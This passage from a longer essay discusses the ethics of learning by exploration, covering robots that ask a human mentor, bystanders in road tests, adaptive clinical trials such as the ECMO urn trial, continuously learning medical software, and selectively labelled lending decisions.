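A robot can also improve without exploring on the job. The cheapest substitute is simulation, where it can fall off the same ledge a million times without damage. But simulators differ from the real world, and the difference matters most in rare and violent events, because engineers have little data from such events to check the simulator against.

A second substitute is to train a policy on recorded data, test it and deploy it unchanged. The deployed robot doesn't explore or learn, so reviewers can examine the same policy that will run. The team can collect recordings from the fleet, train a new version and test it before release. Progress is slower, and the recordings contain no outcomes for manoeuvres that nobody has tried. But reviewers check each change in behaviour before release, which wouldn't happen if the robot explored.

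In both their papers, Plaut and his co-authors argue that laboratory preparation cannot be enough for sufficiently general agents, which will eventually meet situations unlike any in their training and may behave unpredictably there. The argument is weaker for a machine with one task in a fenced-off area than for a car that must handle any street. Plaut and his co-authors propose that the agent recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a human, whom they call a mentor.

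The agent first predicts what the mentor would do. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and does as the mentor says. It therefore learns about dangerous actions without trying them.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions whose correct actions are unrelated. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from each wrong guess add up. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, the agent's total extra risk and its rate of asking both fall to zero as the horizon grows. In 2025,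 Plaut and colleagues extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, and proved that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even in a world with traps.

The number of questions is a serious obstacle. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 534,000 when n is 10. At 10 decisions a second, a million steps take 28 hours, so even the smaller figure means 19 questions a minute. Starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce this considerably. The method also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has, and Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use.

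Asking for help also takes time, so it is a safeguard only when the robot or vehicle can wait safely. A surgical robot can often hold still while a surgeon decides, but a car at motorway speed travels 30 metres in the second it takes a person to look up.

For most robots that work near people, the best default is to explore in simulation, deploy a fixed policy that can stop or call for help, and use recordings from deployment to build the next version. Any exploration on the physical robot should take place in an enclosed test area, where engineers have removed hazards it cannot recover from and can reset it after a mistake.

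### A greedy policy can fall into the same traps

Turning exploration off does not remove the danger, because a greedy policy's estimate for an untested action is a guess based on similar actions. Suppose a delivery robot has a well-tested route with a value of 0.70 and could take any of 20 untested shortcuts, each with a true value of 0.50. If its guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, there is a 37% chance that at least one shortcut looks better than the tested route, in which case the greedy policy will take a shortcut. This is not exploration, since the policy is choosing the action that looks best, but the robot is still doing something for the first time. In a bandit problem, a disappointing result would lower the estimate for later attempts, but a robot whose shortcut ends in a stairwell cannot try again.

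Cohen and colleagues found the same gap in their own agent, Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor and otherwise takes the action it expects to be best. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with traps, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Cohen and colleagues do not guarantee that Mentee as a whole is safe, because a bad generalisation could still lead it to destruction while it exploits what it has learned.

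The safety check should therefore cover every action the robot takes, not only exploratory ones, and should use the pessimistic estimate of harm. A floor on average reward can work for bandits, but it does not rule out irreversible harm by a robot, because one fatal step barely changes the average.

### Bystanders who never agreed to a road test

A cyclist riding next to an experimental car can't opt out of the test the way a passenger can, and may not know it is happening. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, includes self-driving cars on public roads among the real-world experiments that can harm people who become involved without knowing or wanting it. University researchers generally need an ethics board's approval to experiment on people, but companies and police forces that run similar experiments often do not. Mollen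 argues that no meaningful difference between the activities justifies this, and that it encourages joint projects to avoid ethical requirements by moving riskier work to the partner with fewer obligations. He proposes applying the same requirements to everyone.

Traffic law and liability still bind a company that needs no ethics approval, but they mostly cover dangerous driving and its consequences, not whether a manoeuvre was necessary or whether the people nearby would have accepted the risk. Mollen's distinction between observing and intervening is useful here, although he warns that the line is not always sharp. A car that records what happens while it drives as well as it can is mainly observing. If it pulls into a narrower gap than it needs to learn how other drivers react, it is intervening, and its operator is responsible for creating the situation.

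The best argument for road tests is that people are dying in ordinary traffic, so delaying a safer technology also means more deaths. That is a reason to let cars gather experience on public roads, but it does not show that they need to explore there. A fleet with a fixed policy meets new situations every day without creating them. An operator who wants its cars to explore on public roads should have to show that it could not learn the same thing from simulation, a closed track or the fleet's recordings.

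A regulator cannot tell whether a driverless car or delivery robot is exploring or still learning just by seeing it on a street. The regulator has to ask the operator whether the software ever chooses an action to gain information, and whether it changes its own behaviour between reviewed releases. If either answer is yes, the regulator should also ask what limits the harm to people outside the vehicle, because a guarantee that the vehicle itself can get home does not protect them.

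## Clinical trials: decide whether randomising patients is permissible

Engineers can often test a robot's riskier moves in a simulator or on a closed track, but medicine has no such substitute for most new treatments. *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that treatments with spectacular results in test tubes and mice often do nothing for people or leave them worse off. Researchers therefore eventually have to try a new treatment on patients, and to find out whether it works better than the existing one, they must give the new treatment to some patients and the existing one to others.

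Randomising patients conflicts with a doctor's duty to give every patient the treatment the doctor judges best. A doctor who always follows that duty is running a greedy policy. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, cites Richard Royall's view that once the evidence favours treatment A enough to justify giving treatment B less often, the next patient should get A for certain. But if the first few patients on the better treatment happen to do badly, doctors who all reason this way will drop it and never learn that it was better.

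Comparing treatments using old medical records is unreliable because doctors choose treatments based on their patients' condition. If they save the new treatment for their sickest patients, it will look worse than it is. Random assignment prevents this because the treatment patients receive no longer depends on how ill they are, but it also means that treatments are chosen by chance when patients expect a doctor to choose.

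The conflict grows as results come in. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry (2025) recalls thinking that rolling a die might be reasonable for the first few patients, but that it seemed unethical to keep assigning people to treatments that were doing badly. He then learned that trialists avoided the dilemma by not looking at the results, which he also considers unethical.

### Whose uncertainty counts

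The usual justification for random assignment is equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. In Charles Fried's original version, individual equipoise, the investigator must be indifferent between the treatments. Few investigators could stay indifferent for long. Someone who has spent years developing a drug usually expects it to work, and even a neutral doctor will start to favour one treatment after the first ten results.

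In 1987 Benjamin Freedman proposed a more robust version, clinical equipoise, which lasts as long as the community of informed experts disagrees or is unsure about which treatment is better. A doctor who prefers A can then enrol a patient who may get B, because other competent doctors would have prescribed B. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists prefer A and 40 prefer B. A patient who sees one of them at random already has a 40% chance of getting B, so a trial that offers the same chance does not lower the standard of care.

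*Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* (Hey, 2019) draws two requirements from clinical equipoise: every participant must receive at least competent care, and taking part must not systematically disadvantage anyone. Sim credits Nicolas Fillion with a further condition, that the trial must be able to resolve the uncertainty or help resolve it. A trial too small or too lopsided to change any expert's mind exposes its participants to risk without reducing that uncertainty.

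Some ethicists doubt that equipoise alone can settle whether a trial is permissible. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (2026) keeps equipoise for conventional two-arm trials but argues that it gives less guidance on newer cancer trials, including adaptive ones, and that judging the risks to their participants also requires other ethical tools.

### What patients think they are agreeing to

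Equipoise makes it acceptable to offer a patient random assignment, but the patient still has to agree. Informed consent requires patients to understand the risks and to know that their treatment will be assigned at random. Even after a careful explanation, many participants believe that the trial team chose their treatment to suit their medical needs, which is known as the "therapeutic misconception". Sim also describes "therapeutic misestimation", in which participants overestimate the trial's benefits or underestimate its harms.

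Recruiters can encourage both errors by presenting the new treatment as an opportunity. Hey argues that the treatment's hoped-for benefit cannot justify the risks to participants, because the trial is testing whether that benefit exists. The benefit to future patients has to justify those risks, and the consent process should make that clear.

### Letting the results change the odds

Response-adaptive randomisation is meant to reduce the conflict. It still assigns treatments by chance but changes each treatment's odds as results come in, usually to favour the one doing better. Thompson sampling is one version. Another is the randomised play-the-winner rule, which assigns treatments as if by drawing coloured balls from an urn. A team at the University of Michigan used this rule in a trial that statisticians still argue about.

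*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reports a trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood so that the lungs can rest. The team enrolled newborns whose chance of dying on the best conventional treatment was at least 80%. In earlier work without a control group, 28 of 40 infants of similar weight who were close to death had survived on ECMO. The team felt obliged to run a randomised trial but did not want to withhold a potentially lifesaving treatment from half the infants.

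The urn started with one ECMO ball and one conventional ball. For each infant, the team drew a ball at random, assigned that treatment and put the ball back. They then added an ECMO ball if an infant survived on ECMO or died on conventional treatment, and a conventional ball if an infant died on ECMO or survived on conventional treatment. Once the urn had gained ten balls of one type, randomisation would stop and later infants would get the treatment that had done better.

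| Infant | ECMO balls : conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 | 4 : 1 | 80% | ECMO | Survived |
| 5 | 5 : 1 | 83% | ECMO | Survived |
| 6 | 6 : 1 | 86% | ECMO | Survived |
| 7 | 7 : 1 | 88% | ECMO | Survived |
| 8 | 8 : 1 | 89% | ECMO | Survived |
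| 9 | 9 : 1 | 90% | ECMO | Survived |
| 10 | 10 : 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |
| 11 and 12 | Randomisation over | 100% | ECMO | Both survived |

Eleven infants received ECMO and lived, although one had a brain haemorrhage that left severe neurological damage. The one infant who received conventional treatment died. Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study proved ECMO improves survival.

Many of their colleagues were unconvinced. The case for a difference rested on a single control patient, who was also the most severely ill infant in the study. Another hospital had meanwhile reported that all 15 of its infants with the same underlying condition survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

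The lack of controls was a foreseeable result of the design. Suppose every infant on ECMO would live and every infant on conventional treatment would die. The urn would then gain an ECMO ball each time, and the chance of at most one control among the ten randomised infants would be 36%. So the more effective ECMO was, the less likely the trial was to produce a convincing comparison. Bartlett and colleagues later wished they had started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, the same calculation gives 13%.

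The consent procedure was also unusual. The team randomised infants first and then sought consent only from the parents of those assigned to ECMO, reasoning that only a new treatment needs consent. This spared distraught parents a confusing choice and avoided asking them to agree to an operation their child might not get. But nobody asked the parents of the infant who died whether their child could be randomised.

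### Why a second trial followed

*Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes how Ware and doctors at two Harvard hospitals decided that the Michigan results did not justify routine use of ECMO. They still had reason to expect a large benefit, because their own records showed that 11 of 13 infants with severe disease had died on conventional treatment in 1982 and 1983. They therefore wanted to compare the two treatments directly and to stop early if one was clearly failing.

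Their trial randomised infants in equal numbers until four had died on one treatment. Every new infant would then receive the other treatment until it had either 28 survivors, enough to establish that it was better, or four deaths. In the randomised phase, all nine infants on ECMO survived, while four of the ten on conventional treatment died, which ended randomisation. The next 20 infants all received ECMO and 19 survived, bringing the total number of ECMO survivors to 28, and the team stopped the trial. Ware concluded that ECMO improves survival, with a 95% lower limit of 13 percentage points on the benefit.

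The hospitals' records suggested a survival rate of 15% on conventional treatment, but 60% of the infants who received it in the trial survived. Comparing ECMO with those records instead of a control group would have put its benefit at about 85 percentage points, roughly twice the 40 points that the randomised phase showed.

Some of Ware's colleagues thought that randomisation should have continued after the fourth death, because the last 20 infants had no controls treated at the same time. Neonatology on the Web's history of the treatment dates the definitive evidence to after Ware's trial. The Michigan trial had only one control, but ten more infants received conventional treatment in Ware's trial, and four of them died. The Michigan design therefore spared fewer infants conventional treatment than it seemed to. More controls in the Michigan trial might have made some of those ten assignments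 unnecessary.

### What each design gives up

*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) shows the general pattern behind the ECMO dispute in simulated trials with 148 patients and two treatments that succeed 30% and 50% of the time. Power is the chance of detecting this difference. The false-positive rate is the chance of concluding that there is a benefit when both treatments succeed 30% of the time.

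| Allocation | Patients on the better treatment | Expected successes | Power | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 59.2 | 81% | 5.2% |
| Adaptive (Thompson sampling) | 69% | 64.9 | 80% | 6.6% |
| Greedy | 78% | 67.8 | 23% | 4.6% |

Greedy allocation helps the most patients inside the trial on average, but it misses a large real difference between treatments more than three times out of four. It nearly always ends with very few patients on one treatment, and in 17% of runs it abandons the better one. Its false-positive rate is close to those of the other methods only because Villar and colleagues adjusted the statistical test to keep it there.

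Greedy allocation also distorts the estimates. It keeps assigning a treatment that has a lucky start, which corrects the estimate, but it can abandon one that has an unlucky start, leaving its estimate too low. In these simulations, the average observed success rate was 14% for the worse treatment, against a true rate of 30%, and 42% for the better one, against a true rate of 50%. The difference between them would look nearly 40% larger than it is.

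This makes greedy allocation a poor design for a confirmatory trial, which is meant to settle whether a treatment should enter routine use. Suppose doctors adopt the new treatment only if the trial detects a benefit. Compared with equal allocation, the greedy trial gains 8.6 successes among its own patients, but it so often misses the benefit that it loses about 0.12 successes per later patient, which cancels the gain after 74 later patients. The greedy trial also fails Fillion's condition, since its participants bear the risks of a trial that will probably leave experts as uncertain as before.

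Adaptive allocation does much better by the same calculation. The Thompson sampling trial gains 5.7 successes within the trial and loses so little power that equal allocation would overtake it only after roughly 2,000 later patients. This ignores the Thompson sampling trial's slightly higher false-positive rate. The trade is a good one for a rare disease with few future patients, but a poor one for heart disease, where nearly everyone who could benefit is outside the trial.

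The argument for adaptive allocation is stronger when a trial compares several new treatments with a control. In simulations with four arms and 423 patients, Thompson sampling had both more successes than equal allocation (172 against 148) and more power (88% against 81%), because it moved patients away from the weaker new treatments while still assigning some to the control. Villar and colleagues also tested a rule that reserves one patient in four for the control and assigns the rest by a bandit method. This rule had 182 successes and 93% power, while the greedy policy had 185 successes but only 21% power. Most of the loss of power therefore comes from assigning too few patients to the control, which a designer can prevent with a fixed quota.

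The table omits two further risks. The first is that adaptive randomisation can assign more patients to the worse treatment. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, simulated trials of 200 patients with success rates of 25% and 35%. The worse treatment received over 20 more patients than the better one in about 14% of trials under plain Thompson sampling, 7% under a simple coin toss and 4% under a tempered version of Thompson sampling like the one in the table, which starts close to equal odds. This happened in about 1% of trials under urn rules, but these rules also helped few extra patients.

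The other risk is that patients change while the trial is running. If later patients are healthier and most of them receive the treatment that happened to lead early on, that treatment will look better than it is. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 100-patient trials in which the treatments were equally good but success rates rose by 24 percentage points over the trial. One rule designed to benefit participants produced a false positive almost 25% of the time, compared with 5% without the rise. The error rate increased much less under rules that protected the control arm. Statistical corrections exist, but they reduce the trial's power.

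### The 2026 dispute in *Clinical Trials*

The ethical argument resumed in August 2026, when *Clinical Trials* published *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* by Baas, Pin and colleagues. They use "adaptive" for any change made in response to a trial's own data under rules written in advance, including early stopping and changes to the sample size or the odds of receiving each treatment. They argue that no design should be the default, and that trial designers should justify their choice by how well it produces useful evidence, spares participants avoidable harm and uses scarce resources.

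In a commentary on the article, the biostatistician Colin Begg called response-adaptive randomisation "explicitly unethical". Baas and colleagues say his reasons depend on treating equipoise as an even split of opinion. Robertson and colleagues describe the argument that usually accompanies this view, which is that once the odds favour one treatment, investigators have a preferred treatment and are knowingly assigning some patients to the other.

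Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, reply that equipoise never required an even split, for three reasons.

- No individual expert needs to be uncertain, because a trial can be valuable when experts hold strong but conflicting views.
- Expert opinion is rarely divided equally, either at the start of a trial or later.
- If 40% of experts favour a treatment, they may ethically give it to their own patients every time. It can't then be wrong for a trial to give it to patients some of the time.

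The third reason answers the objection that unequal odds are unethical in themselves. It also justifies the many ordinary trials that assign two patients to one treatment for every one assigned to the other. But it holds only while a reasonable minority of informed experts would still recommend the trailing treatment, and an allocation formula does not measure that support. A patient's chance of receiving that treatment can fall to 5% without anyone checking whether any experts still support it. An adaptive trial therefore needs a rule, written in advance, for closing an arm.

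The reply also does not settle why the odds should change at all. Sim challenges those who defend changing odds as a way to protect participants, arguing that if early results are strong enough to show that one treatment is worse, the trial should stop or drop that arm instead of moving only some patients off it. Hey argues that while experts remain genuinely uncertain, there is no reason to think that patients gain by being assigned to one arm rather than another. The philosopher Alex London, a co-author of the rejoinder, gives an answer that Sim discusses, which is that the changing odds imitate an ideal health system. In that system, experts revise their views as evidence arrives, so a patient's chance of getting a treatment matches the share of experts who would recommend it.

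A simpler answer is that evidence comes in degrees. Results can show that A is more likely to be the better treatment long before they persuade every informed supporter of B. In the simulations above, acting on that early evidence produced about six more successes in 148 patients. Hey's claim therefore goes too far, because participants as a group do benefit. But the benefit is small, and as Sim says, it does not help a patient who is assigned the treatment that is doing worse. A trial team can claim to help more of its participants, but not to give each of them the care a doctor would choose.

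Sim raises several other objections about welfare and consent, and they differ in strength.

An adaptive trial may need more patients to reach the same power, so more people may receive the worse treatment even though their share is smaller. In the two-arm simulation of 148 patients, however, power was nearly the same under both methods, and 74 patients received the worse treatment under equal allocation compared with about 47 under Thompson sampling. At that rate, the adaptive trial would have to grow to about 235 patients before 74 of them received the worse treatment.

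**Early and late patients.** In an adaptive trial, the first people to enrol have roughly even odds of getting the better treatment, and later patients have better odds. Patients whose condition allows it may wait for those better odds, but the sickest cannot. Early participants are no worse off than they would be in a trial of the same size with equal randomisation, which weakens the objection that the design is unfair to them. The objection still matters if people in poor health make up most of the early group.

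**Consent.** Patients already struggle to understand randomisation with equal odds. In an adaptive trial they also have to understand that the odds change, that the treatment currently ahead may turn out to be worse, and that they may still get the one that is behind. Hearing that the odds follow the results may strengthen their belief that their treatment is being chosen for their benefit. Sim argues that the team should also tell existing participants when the odds change, which could lead people on the treatment that is behind to drop out and would make it hard to conceal which treatment each person is receiving. The consent problem is his most serious objection because no allocation formula can fix it.

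A simpler alternative is to keep equal odds and schedule a few interim analyses, with rules for stopping if one treatment is clearly ahead. Begg considers such designs so common that comparing adaptive trials with completely fixed ones is a straw man. Baas and colleagues reply that a 2016 review found only 74 of them among 54,752 registered trials. Whoever is right about current practice, an adaptive design should have to perform better than this simpler one. An ethics committee can ask the team to simulate both and report how many patients would get the worse treatment under each, how often each would reach the wrong answer, and how well each holds up if patients change during the trial. If the adaptive design would produce only a few more successes in a common disease, its harder consent process is a good reason to refuse it.

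### Ordinary care is a different case

Outside a trial, patients expect doctors to choose greedily, prescribing the treatment that looks best for them, and doctors owe them that. The Belmont Report separates practice, which aims only at the well-being of the individual patient, from research, which aims at general knowledge. A doctor who prescribes greedily is not trying to prove to other doctors that the treatment works, so low statistical power is no objection to the prescription. The same reasoning applies to hospital software that recommends the treatment with the highest estimated success rate.

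Software that explores in ordinary care differs from a clinical trial because its patients came for treatment and have not agreed to take part in an experiment. A hospital that wants such software should run it as a trial, with ethics review, consent and a stopping rule.

Records from greedy care are still poor evidence for comparing treatments. If doctors drop a treatment after a bad start, its average stays low because no new results come in to correct it, as in the simulations. Disagreement among doctors helps by keeping more than one treatment in use, although the patients who receive each may differ. If the records raise a real doubt about an abandoned treatment, the hospital should settle it with a trial rather than let the software experiment unannounced.

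### Medical software that keeps learning

Medical practice is harder to distinguish from research when the software learns from the patients it helps to treat. Most medical systems that regulators have approved are "locked", so the same input always produces the same output. An "adaptive" system keeps changing as it collects data in use. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* that using an adaptive system is research and that the patients are research subjects.

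Their main argument is that learning after deployment should count as research because it uses essentially the same process as the model's original training, which they count as research. The patient would usually get the same benefit from a locked copy of the system, so the point of learning from that patient's data is to improve the care of others.

They add that the arrangement creates bad incentives. A manufacturer whose product improves with use has a reason to encourage its use on patients who don't need it, especially those whose rare conditions would make their data valuable. The system may also learn a false association, or an update may erase what it had learned before. Even an improvement can cause errors if doctors still rely on their experience of the older version.

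Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for a device that learns only about the person using it, such as an implant that gets better at predicting one patient's seizures. The exception ends if the manufacturer uses the results to improve other people's devices.

The main rival view comes from supporters of the "learning healthcare system", in which hospitals routinely learn from the care they give. Ruth Faden and her co-authors argued in 2013 that the need for oversight should depend on an activity's risks and benefits, not on whether it is called research. Others would treat continuous learning as quality improvement, which often avoids research review, or compare it to a surgeon trying a new technique. Sparrow and colleagues reply that quality improvement aims to improve care in one place, whereas these systems produce knowledge for use elsewhere. A new operation offers its patient hope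 of better treatment, but learning from a patient's data usually does not.

Sparrow and colleagues' argument is strongest for software that explores, because it changes a patient's treatment in order to learn. The argument is weaker for a greedy system that only records the results of care it would have recommended anyway. The patient's data still serve other people, and the next update may still make the system worse, but no patient has received a treatment that looked worse just so the system could learn. Faden's test of risk and burden fits that case better than full research rules. Sparrow and colleagues themselves accept that an ethics board could allow spoken consent, or waive consent, where the risk is low.

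They also raise a problem that consent may not solve. If hospitals pool their data so that every copy of the system learns the same thing, the update that is best overall can be worse for some groups. Patients in those groups would then have contributed to a system that treats people like them less well. They consider, as one option, letting a limited set of devices learn under research rules and releasing the tested result to all the others.

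The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, has treated the matter as one of product safety. In 2019 it proposed that manufacturers include in their application a plan for how the software would change and how they would control the risks. Critics objected that the proposal gave little detail on monitoring after release and would leave it to manufacturers. In December 2022, Congress gave such plans a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Once the FDA has authorised a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. In its December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

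These plans suit software that changes in tested batches better than software that changes after every patient, because a reviewer can judge a batch against limits set in advance. An authorised plan covers only the device's safety and effectiveness, not whether patients have agreed to take part in an experiment. A hospital whose software explores therefore needs an ethics board's approval even if the FDA has authorised every change the software can make.

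## Lending: weigh bad loans against applicants who are never tested

A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it approves the loan, whereas a clinical trial produces a result whichever treatment a patient receives. Researchers call data like the lender's selectively labelled, because they contain outcomes only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

A lender can lack repayment records for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public records from LendingClub, an American online lender. For 2012, they contain 337,277 refused applications and 53,367 loans with a known outcome, of which 8,644 ended in default. So 86% of these applications have no repayment record. The files also record different facts about the two groups. For example, they give the amount a refused applicant asked for, but the amount shown for a borrower may be what remained after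 LendingClub reduced the request.

*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes lending as a two-armed bandit problem in which refusing a loan always gives zero reward. A greedy lender that underestimates a group can therefore keep refusing it indefinitely.

### How a cut-off stays wrong

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated this with FICO scores, a common measure of creditworthiness in the United States. Their simulated bank makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It first lends only to applicants above a cut-off score, fits a model to the repayments, and then lends to everyone whose predicted repayment rate is above 70%. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, on scores from 300 to 820, the learned model was essentially useless, even though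 each run drew 10,000 scores. Lower starting cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

They also prove that repeated retraining may not help. Suppose the first rule is too strict, and update t has at most a δₜ chance of approving anyone the previous rule refused. Then the probability that the rule is still wrong after T updates is at least 1 − (δ₀ + … + δ_T). Some common learning algorithms change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data, so a lender using one would never relax its rule if all its approved borrowers repaid.

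This proof depends heavily on its assumption about updates. A model fitted to data in which repayment rises steadily with credit score can extend that trend below its own cut-off, and may then approve people it used to refuse, without any exploration. The danger is greatest when refused applicants differ from approved ones in a way the trend misses.

### Approving some applicants at random

Kilbertus and colleagues' remedy is an "exploring policy". Write π₀(x) for the probability that the lender approves an applicant with recorded characteristics x. The policy is exploring if

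π₀(x) > 0 for every set of applicants that has a positive probability of turning up.

The lender can then use its own loans to estimate how any other rule π would perform. If y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, and c is the repayment rate at which lending breaks even, the estimated value per applicant is

(1/N) × Σ π(xᵢ)(yᵢ − c) / π₀(xᵢ), summed over the approved applicants,

where N counts everyone who applied. A borrower who had a 5% chance of approval counts 20 times, to stand in for the 19 similar people whom the lender refused. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender with such data can get as close as it likes to the value of the best rule. The proof ignores sampling error, which can be large. If 500 similar people apply and each has a 5% chance, the lender gets only about 25 results.

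Deciding every application by coin toss would meet the condition, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider that too costly or unethical. They suggest a "semi-logistic" rule, which approves everyone at or above the model's cut-off and gives the rest a chance of approval that shrinks the further they fall below it. An applicant one unit below the cut-off has a 27% chance, and one three units below has a 5% chance.

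The evidence for exploring policies comes from synthetic data and from the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in Florida, where approval meant release and a rearrest counted as failure. On the COMPAS data, a fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it, and after 100 of the 200 rounds their cumulative results were also better. They also produced smaller differences in release rates between white and other defendants. Kilbertus and colleagues had to treat the COMPAS records as complete, although these probably have selective labels too.

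### What a test of refused applicants is worth

Suppose a lender earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 600 on a default. Lending breaks even when 85.7% of borrowers repay (600/700). The lender refuses a band of applicants because it expects only 80% of them to repay. That estimate combines a 20% chance that the true repayment rate is 90% with an 80% chance that it is 77.5%. If the true rate is 90%, the lender is turning away 10,000 profitable customers a year.

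| True repayment rate | Probability | Profit on 500 test loans | Defaults in the test | Yearly profit after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 15,000 | 50 | 300,000 |
| 77.5% | 80% | −28,750 | about 113 | 0 (the lender stops) |
| Expected value | | −20,000 | 100 | 60,000 |

A greedy lender never makes these loans, because each loses 40 on average. The test costs 20,000 but is expected to bring in 60,000 in the first year alone, a net gain of 40,000.

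The lender can also tell these two rates apart with 200 loans instead of 500. Suppose it opens the band if no more than 29 of the 200 borrowers default. It will wrongly keep the band closed less than 2% of the time if the true repayment rate is 90%, and wrongly open it about 0.3% of the time if the rate is 77.5%. The expected cost, including a year of losses from such mistakes, falls to about 10,500, and the expected number of defaults falls from 100 to 40. If the true rate were close to 85.7%, the lender would need many more loans to tell whether to open the band, but a mistake would cost it little.

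These figures assume that results arrive before the lender has to decide again. With three-year loans, the lender would wait years for final results, so it should make the test loans in batches and watch for missed payments.

### When the borrower's losses count

The table leaves out the harm to people who default, who may face collection calls, court action and a damaged credit record. Let h be the harm from one default, in the same units as the lender's profit. The 500-loan test causes 100 expected defaults. If the true repayment rate is 90%, opening the band causes another 1,000 a year. The chance of that is 20%, so the expected number is 200 a year. The first-year gain is therefore 40,000 − 300h, which is negative if h exceeds 133, less than a quarter of what the lender loses on a default. Over five years, the gain is negative if h exceeds about 255. If h is above 300, lending to this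 band does more harm than good even at a 90% repayment rate.

Borrowers who repay usually gain too, or they would not have applied. If each gains 50, the first-year total rises by 110,000 and the limit on h rises from 133 to 500. The verdict therefore depends on h and on how much these borrowers gain, and a lender's accounts contain neither number.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) accounts for another effect on borrowers, the change in their credit scores. In its lending simulation, a borrower's score rises by one point after repayment, falls by one after a default, and stays the same after a refusal. By that rule, the 500 test loans would raise about 400 scores and lower about 100. Refusal also harms applicants, because someone who never gets a loan cannot build a record.

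The harm and the benefit still fall on different people. Nine-tenths of the expected defaults occur in the case where the true repayment rate is 77.5%. The lender then closes the band, so later applicants gain nothing from those defaults. These borrowers did ask for the loans, unlike a patient who receives the treatment that looks worse. But an applicant may take approval to mean that the loan is affordable, when the lender expects one in five such borrowers to default. A lender that explores should therefore tell applicants, before they sign, that it is doing so.

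### The South African experiment

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, measured how such loans affect borrowers. They worked with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The lender offered four-month loans at 200% annual interest, and the median loan in the experiment was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income.

Over two months in 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted about 3,000 new applicants. They approved 1,405 as usual and ruled out 705 for reasons such as suspected fraud or very poor credit history. That left 787 marginal rejects. A computer chose 325 of these at random for a second look, with a 50% chance for those with better credit scores and a 25% chance for the others. Officers were told to approve the 325, but their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk, and they made loans to only 53%. Of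 the other 462, who formed the control group, 2% received a loan.

An independent firm surveyed the applicants 6 to 12 months later, after the loans had fallen due, and reached 80% of the households. Compared with the control group, people given a second look were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, apparently because the money helped them deal with problems that would have kept them from work. Their households were 5.8 percentage points less likely to report hunger, and their incomes were higher. Karlan and Zinman combined all the outcomes into an index, which rose by 0.07 standard deviations. Only about half of the people given a second look received a loan, so the effects on borrowers were roughly twice as large.

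Mental health got worse on average, mainly through increased stress. The evidence for this was weaker, and the decline was statistically significant only among women. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that studies poverty programmes, men had fewer symptoms of depression despite feeling more stressed. Credit records 15 to 27 months after the experiment showed no sign of a debt trap. People given a second look were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower.

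The lender also made money on the marginal loans. Of the 172 marginal borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary new customers. Karlan and Zinman estimate a profit of about $32 per marginal loan, well below the profit on ordinary loans, but call the exact amounts speculative.

This is good evidence that refusing everyone below a cut-off can harm both the lender and the applicants, but it doesn't settle the worked example. The survey results are averages, so they can't show how the roughly 49 borrowers who failed to repay in full fared. The price of the loans also made the test cheap for the lender. A 1,000-rand loan brought in 1,470 rand when repaid in full, so the lender could break even before staff costs if 68% of borrowers repaid and the rest paid nothing. A bank that charges ordinary rates can absorb far fewer defaults. The officers also chose which half of the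 second-look group to approve, so the results may not hold for a purely random draw.

Nobody told the applicants that chance had played a part in the lending decisions. No one who would normally have qualified was refused because of the experiment, which removes the most serious objection to the secrecy. But that does not explain why the borrowers could not have been told that the lender had first judged them a poor risk.

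### Testing just below the cut-off

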